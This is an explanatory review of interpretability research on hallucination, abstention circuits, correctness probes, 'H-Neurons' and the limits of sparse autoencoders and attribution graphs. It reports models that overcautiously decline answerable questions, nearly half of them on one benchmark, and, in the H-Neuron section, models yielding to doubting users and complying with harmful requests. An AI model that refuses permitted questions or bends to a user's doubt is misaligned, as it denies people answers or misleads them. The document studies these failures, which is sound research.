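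A model can say it doesn't know something that it does know. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, but it answered correctly without that instruction. In the attribution graph, features for children's speech and a feature for problems that are hard to solve strengthened the "I don't know" response. When the researchers kept the preschool instruction but asked for the square root of 25, the feature for hard problems was inactive and the model answered.

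Models also differ in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested which names a panel of language models recognised. Some often declined when they did not recognise a name, while others always produced a confident biography, even of the wrong person. Since nearly all current language models are transformers, a difference this large probably comes from training.

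### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Not recognising a name is only one reason to abstain. A question may ask about the future or rest on a false premise, or a document may lack the information the user wants. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied such questions by looking at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes anything. They compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention:

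Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)

Each z is a token's score before softmax. If "Paris" has a score of 14 and "Unfortunately" a score of 11, the margin is 3 and the model is about to answer. A negative margin means that it is about to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that begin abstentions, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I", and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. This classification is crude, but the sign of the margin matched whether the full reply was an answer or an abstention in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained.

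They tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families on three benchmarks, each of which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions:

- In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, because they concern unsolved problems or future events.
- In SQuAD 2.0, the model reads a passage that does not support an answer.
- In MuSiQue, the question requires several steps, and one of the documents needed is missing.

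The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. So information about answerability reaches the end of the computation. But the margin still favored answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and see it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

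Because the residual stream is a sum, they could split the margin among the model's components:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)

Here v_k is the contribution of attention head or feed-forward sublayer k, and κ contains the remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one pushes it towards abstaining.

To find the components that matter, they attached a gate to each candidate, which multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. From that starting point, they continued the training in two separate runs, one with an added pressure to open every gate and the other with an added pressure to close every gate. The gates of unimportant components opened in the first run and closed in the second.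 They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

Together, these components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, with a median of 5.2%. The method limits this size, because Nguyen and colleagues put gates on only 72 to 87 preselected candidates per model. But when they quadrupled the number of candidates in three of the models, the circuit grew by at most three components. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same decision as the full margin in 88% of cases.

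### Do the abstention signals come too late and too weak?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute unsupported answers to the order and strength of the signals. When they added up the contributions layer by layer, the total moved towards answering over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it gave an unsupported answer, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the decision.

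The evidence for this order is fairly good. In all ten models, components that promote commitment outnumbered those that promote abstention through the first 80% of the layers. But the abstention components were only slightly deeper on average, by 2% to 14% of the model's depth in the three models for which Nguyen and colleagues report the gap. The early part of the running total is also approximate, like the logit lens.

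The claim that abstention signals are weak is harder to assess, partly because the labels are misleading. The gates sort components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The gates label it "abstention-promoting" even though it always pushes towards answering. By the same rule, they would label a component "commitment-promoting" if it lowered the margin by 1 on answerable questions and by 4 on unanswerable ones, although a useful abstention signal should behave this way.

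This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often. Of all test questions, 31.7% changed from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when random components were removed. If many of the commitment-promoting components help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, removing them should have this effect.

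Across ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. This is the expected direction, but the difference comes entirely from Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, the averages were 9.2% and 9.5%, respectively.

Amplifying the components gave clearer results. With the abstention-promoting components at up to three times their normal strength, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect, of similar size. The models declined 21.0% of answerable questions and answered 41.8% of unanswerable ones.

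At moderate strengths, the commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components were about equally effective. A large imbalance appeared only at ten times normal strength and above, where amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones could not eliminate unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that abstention signals are too weak to guarantee abstention. But at such strengths, one component's output overwhelms the rest of the residual stream. In seven of the ten models, the rate of unsupported answers at 100 times normal strength had returned to within one percentage point of its starting value. The extreme settings may just have disrupted the computation.

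### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also used the circuit to better decide when to answer, without changing the language model. For each question, they recorded the contributions of the circuit's 16 to 64 components and added a few summary statistics. A small neural network used these to estimate the probability that the question was answerable, and the system abstained if the estimate fell below a threshold.

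This policy raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 percentage points over the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The reported figures also make it possible to calculate how often the models answered unanswerable questions, given equal numbers of both kinds:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered, margin alone | Unanswerable questions answered, with policy | Answerable questions declined, margin alone | Answerable questions declined, with policy |
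|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

About four fifths of the improvement therefore comes from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. Unsupported answers fell by only about five points on average. They became much rarer on KUQ but more than twice as common on MuSiQue, where the models had originally declined almost half of the questions they should have answered. This overcaution means that weak abstention signals can't be the general problem. A stricter threshold would reduce unsupported answers but increase false abstentions.

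The choice of components matters. A network trained on the same number of random components from outside the circuit reached 69.4% accuracy, practically no better than the margin. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's full internal vectors without identifying any circuit, reached an average of 79.2%. The network trained on the circuit's components scored about two points higher than HaMI while using far fewer numbers.

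The policy also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks not used in training. Those tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but Nguyen and colleagues had to locate the circuit and train the policy again for each. Locating the circuit in the 27-billion-parameter model took 78 minutes on one high-end chip. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

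An unsupported answer in this study is not always a hallucination. In one of the two cases that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail, the model read a passage about a Scottish election in which Labour lost many of its key figures. The question wrongly assumed that many key figures from some party had returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as an error because the question has no valid answer, but the reply is close to what the passage says. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which firmly favored abstaining, but other parts of the model raised the total margin to 1.37, which favored answering.

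Conversely, the study does not count a wrong answer to an answerable question as an error. If a model gives the wrong year for a statute, its decision to answer still counts as correct. Because of this limit, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, we can infer little from their results about benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer and a model should abstain only when it does not know that answer. The Karpathy error is also outside the study's scope, because Karpathy has written papers that the model could have named.

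### What a designer could infer

The separate contributions of a few components predict answerability better than their sum does, which is the most useful result for a designer. The policy has an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same test questions. A standard transformer merges these contributions before it chooses its first word. A new design could instead have a separate output for deciding whether to abstain, with direct access to the components. But Nguyen and colleagues achieved much the same by attaching a small network to a trained transformer. They propose better control of existing models, not a new architecture.

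The order of the components recurs in five model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all ten models are transformers that went through post-training, so either the shared architecture or similar training could have produced the order. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same transformer with different examples of abstention and checking whether the order changes. The default refusal in Claude and the reuse of base-model features in Gemma both suggest that post-training strongly influences when a model declines to answer.

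The Karpathy error suggests a more specific change to the architecture. A transformer can recognise a name without recalling the fact the user asked for, and in Claude recognising the name seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal. With a memory that returned a clear signal when it held no matching record, a model could instead abstain because the fact was missing. None of these studies built such a memory, and it would not prevent errors when the stored record is wrong.

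## Can a hallucination be detected in a model's internal activity?

The policy trained on the Commit-Abstain Circuit estimates whether a question has an answer, so it can't detect a wrong answer to a question that has one, such as the wrong year for a statute. Correctness probes target such errors and often detect them far better than chance. Researchers disagree about what these probes pick up, which matters for designing architectures that prevent these errors.

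### How to train and score a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model answer questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" in its own words and discarded refusals. A linear probe turns h, the vector at one layer and one token, into a probability that the answer is right:

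p = σ(w · h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, to bring p close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues used one set of questions to choose the best layer and another to measure the AUROC.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they read. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues instead read the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that goes on to describe the city. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, on sentences where a gender stereotype can mislead a reader about who a pronoun refers to, and on maths problems.

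| Detector | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The detector in the first row needs no training. It treats an answer containing a low-scoring token as more likely to be a guess. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, reading the exact answer helped much less on trivia, scoring 0.83 against 0.81 at the last token of the reply. The probe at the end of the question also does fairly well, although the model has not answered yet, so the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get such a question right, perhaps from how obscure the subject is.

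### Information that does not reach the answer

Orgad and colleagues then had the model generate 30 answers to each question, with some randomness, and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, mostly those where the model seldom gave the right answer or gave right and wrong answers about equally often.

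A probe can therefore use the model's activity to tell a right answer from a wrong one, even when the model usually produces the wrong one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training for likely text may override the information about which answer is right. But the probe judges an already written answer, and recognising a right answer is easier than producing it. The probe also learned from examples labelled right or wrong, which the model did not have. So the model might not have been able to use the information to answer better.

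A probe is not very useful in practice if it only works on questions like those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, partly because probes also got credit for ranking wrong answers above right ones. The model's own token scores, which don't require training a probe, did about as well. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, rather than one general signal of truth.

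### Long answers, one token at a time

A long medical or legal answer can mix true statements with invented ones, so a single score for the whole answer is not much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They asked models for detailed answers about court cases, famous people, research citations and many other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. If the search was inconclusive, the item counted as hallucinated.

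Because a phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits, Obeso and colleagues gradually shifted the weight during training toward the highest-scoring token in each phrase. They also trained a second version of the probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table compares both versions with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

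| Detector | AUROC, long answers | Hallucinated entities found at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

These scores measure agreement with imperfect labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes are also designed to detect wrong entities, so they may miss a false claim about how two real people are connected.

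Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers. Some probes also worked on maths solutions, which contain no names or citations to check. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the linear probe scored 0.86 on maths, compared with 0.79 for the best untrained method. This is better transfer than Orgad and colleagues' results would suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the linear probe did no better on maths than semantic entropy.

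Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe improved the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

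The most direct successor is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers used the same prompts with Gemma 3 12B but split detection between two probes. The first finds where each factual claim begins and ends. The second combines the activity across the whole claim to estimate the probability that it is false. The researchers found this split critical for reliable detection, and then used probes as rewards in training.

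Token-level detection also works in Gemma 4 26B, a newer model in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward sublayers. The best classifier in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) had an average F1 score of 0.69 over five sets of questions. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that the classifier flags, so it is not comparable with an AUROC.

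### Recall or truth?

If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is wrong, but it has not invented the connection. Obama's name and the city appear together in a great deal of text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such an error arises in the same way as a correct answer and therefore looks the same from inside. (Their example of a correct answer from this association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He taught law there.)

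They tested this on about 12,300 factual prompts, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. Otherwise they called it unassociated, as when a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. They then tested how well five signals separated each type of error from correct answers:

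| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row is the most informative, because counting page views requires no access to the model. Much of what the probes detect in unassociated errors may just be the subject's obscurity.

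Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that type, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. This was close to the 29.5% refusal rate for prompts it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for that type only to 33%.

Some of the resemblance comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for relying heavily on the name, as correct answers also do, and they acknowledge that similar attention patterns are therefore expected. A score of 0.69 is also well above chance. They apparently probed the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, so a probe on the answer itself might do better.

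Associated errors were also the smaller group, at 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%), but their share rises with the subject's popularity. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were the kind that probes detect poorly.

The two papers largely agree, despite their opposing titles. Orgad and colleagues found that probes could identify questions on which a model gives many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. A question that a model always answers with Chicago would be in the second group.

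### H-Neurons

The probes described so far combine thousands of numbers, which makes it hard to tell where a signal comes from. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward sublayers that predict hallucination. They put each question from the trivia set TriviaQA to a model ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer. For every neuron j, they then measured its share of the sublayer's output at each token:

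CETT_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the output vector of the sublayer and h_j is neuron j's contribution to it. Gao and colleagues averaged this value over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They trained a linear classifier to give a high score only to the answer tokens of wrong answers, so that it would not select neurons that respond to factual claims in general or to ordinary grammar. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

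These neurons make up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand, depending on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, that is about 35. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. Gao and colleagues balanced the test sets, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | H-Neurons per million | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
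|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
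| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifier learned only from trivia, so its results on biomedical questions are fairly impressive for so few neurons. Results are less consistent in the last column, which covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on these. The right reply to such a question is presumably a refusal, so a high score could also come from the classifier telling refusals apart from answers.

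To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They tested whether the model accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed false information in a passage, gave up a right answer when the user doubted it, and complied with harmful requests. In general, the model did these things more often as the factor increased. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If the unit is percentage points, going from 0 to 3 would add about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. Some of the rates dipped along the way, and Gemma 3 4B became less likely to give in to a doubting user when the factor was high.

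Gao and colleagues call this pattern over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. In their view, hallucination is one example, because the model supplies an answer when the user expects one. This explanation fits errors in which the model should have declined to answer, but the evidence has gaps. They compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but not in the scaling experiments, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. One of the four tests also penalises a model for following the passage in the prompt, even though a lawyer who pastes in a contract wants the model to follow it. They do not report whether suppressing the neurons reduces hallucinations on factual questions, though they do say that simple suppression is not enough for effective control.

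They also claim that H-Neurons originate in pre-training, the next-word training that comes before post-training. When they applied the classifiers without retraining to the base versions of the six models, the AUROC stayed well above 0.5 in all of them and exceeded 0.86 on trivia in the Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of other neurons. These results are good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, as Ferrando and colleagues found for their familiar-name features. They don't show whether the cause is the objective, the data or the architecture, because all six models are transformers trained to predict the next token in large text collections.

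### A second look at the neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., September 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same size and design, and replicated the detection result. With only four to nine neurons selected per dataset, Gemma's AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's scores were slightly lower.

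Overall, Cavus and colleagues found about the same for Gemma as Gao and colleagues did. The trivia-trained classifier from Cavus and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 71% on trivia, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on biomedical questions, while Gao and colleagues reported 77%, 71% and 71%. Cavus and colleagues describe their trivia and biomedical results as better than the original ones, but they compare an AUROC with an accuracy.

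Cavus and colleagues then asked whether the method has a good reason to select particular neurons over others. If two neurons always rise and fall together, they predict hallucination equally well, but a penalty that favours few neurons will keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out.

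The selection also depended on the exact training examples. Cavus and colleagues drew five random samples from the training data, selected neurons from each, and divided the number of neurons that two selections shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, although one in layer 16 recurred across two datasets and both models.

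The intervention results are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. They say this confirms that the neurons have a causal effect, but switching off random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2%, only one percentage point higher. Their significance test compared switching off the selected neurons with no intervention, not with switching off random neurons.

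The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because removing a cause of hallucination should not produce more wrong answers. Perhaps the model declined to answer more often, but the scoring counted every refusal as incorrect, so the accuracy figures can't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The training labels also counted refusals as incorrect, so the classifier may partly detect refusals.

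The selected neurons are best understood as samples from a larger group that carries information about errors. A detector can use any member of this group, but removing the selected neurons might change little because the others could still have the same effect.

### Why a detector is not an explanation

A detector can work without access to the model that made the error. Obeso and colleagues had one model read text that another had written, and applied a probe to the reading model's activity. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for the model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used the same idea to check answers against supplied documents and reached 0.894, or 0.924 when combined with a detector that reads only text. The reading model did not write the false statement, so its activity cannot have caused it. The probe must be detecting something about the text, such as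 an implausible date.

Some detectors use no internal activity. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) combines 33 measurements, including word overlap with the source document and how surprising each word is to a small language model. The method scored 0.840 on a benchmark where two methods that use internal activity scored 0.733 and 0.836. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to mark errors in maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better than a general reasoning model with 32 billion.

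Intervening on a probe's signal tests more directly whether the signal reflects a cause. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, then pushed each model's activity along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. None of the six strengths they tried on each model turned a wrong answer into a right one.

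This result has limits too. If a model never learned a fact, steering its internal state towards "correct" cannot supply it. An exact zero is also surprising, since even a random disturbance should occasionally change a close decision from wrong to right. Roy and colleagues intervened at only one layer and one position at a time, and acknowledge that a different intervention might succeed. Their probes were also fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five larger models the probability of the answer was a better detector. Itkin cites an experiment by Akarlar in which replacing more of the internal state corrected a third of the hallucinations, while the reverse replacement corrupted 87.5% of the correct continuations.

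A developer can use a detector to warn the user or start a web search, regardless of where its signal comes from. A designer who wants to prevent the error needs to know which component produces it and what would happen if that component worked differently. Suppose a probe flags the wrong year for a statute. A larger or separate memory might help if this is an enrichment error, but it would change little if this is an extraction error, in which case the designer should look at how attention selects facts. The probe could give the same warning in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change individual components and see whether the answer changes, as Yu and colleagues did when they swapped outputs between wrong and corrected runs.

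## Why are large models so hard to inspect?

Yu and colleagues could swap components between runs because they used fairly small models that anyone can download. The leading commercial models are much larger, and usually only the companies that built them can inspect them. There are other obstacles besides size and access, and one of these appears even in a layer with two neurons.

### One neuron, several concepts

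The obvious way to study a layer is neuron by neuron, but superposition makes single neurons misleading. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, each as a pattern of activity across both:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1.0 | 0 |
| Paris | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tax law | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A researcher who gave this model sports reports would see neuron 1 respond and might label it "basketball". But the neuron also responds to tax law. Switching it off while the model reads about tax changes the activity from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), which looks like a weak signal for Paris. The output might then change for a reason unrelated to basketball.

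Concepts interfere much less in a real model, because each layer has thousands of dimensions. Two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096. One overlap of that size is harmless, but if 100 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps typically add up to about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16, which could change a close decision.

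Superposition also makes circuits bigger. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an interpretable feature usually combines an extremely large number of neurons, so a circuit described neuron by neuron becomes intractably large. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an account of the field's long-term hopes, Chris Olah (2023) treats superposition as the problem to solve first and leaves the path to larger models for later.

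Sparse autoencoders are the best-known response. In the example, the activity (0.7, 0.7) could represent tax law at strength 1.0, or basketball and Paris at 0.7 each. Both readings reproduce the activity exactly, but the first has a total strength of 1.0 and the second 1.4. Training penalises total strength, so the autoencoder outputs tax law. This is usually sensible, because most texts involve only a few of all possible concepts, but it would be wrong for a report on a basketball game in Paris.

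### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder also fails to reproduce some of the model's activity, and it is hard to tell how much the missing part matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method and reviewed that work in a late 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had found designs with lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but it could not say what the lower error meant in practice. It had also predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes do. They mostly did not, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders.

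Features can be oddly specific. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that was active on text about Texas law and government. If an autoencoder splits a concept among several features like this, a researcher who amplifies one of them tests only part of the concept. The autoencoder's training also starts from random weights, so a second run can divide the same activity differently. Cavus and colleagues found a similar instability in their selection of H-Neurons, which changed with the training sample.

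A missing feature is also hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues discovered that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their tool had no feature for the word. Hallucination research has the same difficulty. If an autoencoder shows no feature for an unfamiliar name, the model may still represent the name as unfamiliar.

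The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, and cites the features for known and unknown entities as a success. It recommends that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset for that purpose instead.

### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

Attribution graphs also have gaps. The method, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's feed-forward sublayers with a more interpretable approximation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the approximation had 30 million features. It doesn't exactly reproduce the original activity, so the graph also contains "error nodes" that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret.

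The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns for each prompt and treats them as fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. This is a serious gap for hallucination research because Yu and colleagues linked extraction errors to attention in the upper layers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe the massive complexity behind even simple answers as their most consistent finding. For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The simplified diagram runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the fuller graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin and includes general features that favor naming a capital. The researchers made the diagram readable by removing weak connections and grouping related features by hand. They estimate that their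 graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* measured how much such simplification loses. It automated the grouping for two prompts about capitals and scored the resulting graphs from 0 to 1. The graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness, roughly the share of each feature's inputs that the graph accounts for. They averaged only 0.53 for replacement, roughly the share of the influence from prompt to answer that passes entirely through the graph's features. Small gaps at each step add up over a chain of several steps.

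A partial explanation can still be correct about the part it covers, and a designer who wants to prevent one kind of error doesn't need to understand everything else the model does. The larger difficulty is that if three quarters of the prompts yield no clear explanation, the hallucinations researchers can explain may differ from the ones they can't.

### Two diagrams, one answer

Even a complete diagram could describe the wrong mechanism. Anthropic's replacement model is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later feed-forward sublayer. This lets the transcoder take shortcuts. For example, it could learn a single early feature that goes straight from Dallas to Austin, instead of one feature for Texas and another for Austin. The output would be the same, and the training penalty would be lower because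 fewer features are active.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this effect in a toy model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which common sparsity penalties favoured. In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained separately for each layer sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

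Researchers can often decide between such diagrams by intervening on the model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that answer if Claude linked Dallas directly to Austin. Not all of their interventions provide independent evidence, because the method holds features in the earlier layers at chosen values, so the results in those layers match the graph automatically. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

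Another kind of non-uniqueness, more important for architecture, is that two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, reviews research on this problem and concludes that even a perfectly accurate explanation describes only one of many possible models. Retraining the same architecture might produce a different mechanism, so a cause found in one model need not come from the architecture.

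### Do findings from small models carry over?

Outside researchers can send prompts to a commercial model, but they generally can't record or change its internal activity. Anthropic could trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku because it has the weights. Most academic work uses open-weight models, which are often small. The evidence for the Commit-Abstain Circuit, for example, comes from models of 3 to 35 billion parameters.

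Some findings do carry over roughly from one model to another. For example, features for familiar and unfamiliar names appear in both a small Gemma model and Claude. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic repeated the rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model. It also seemed to choose its rhyme before writing the line.

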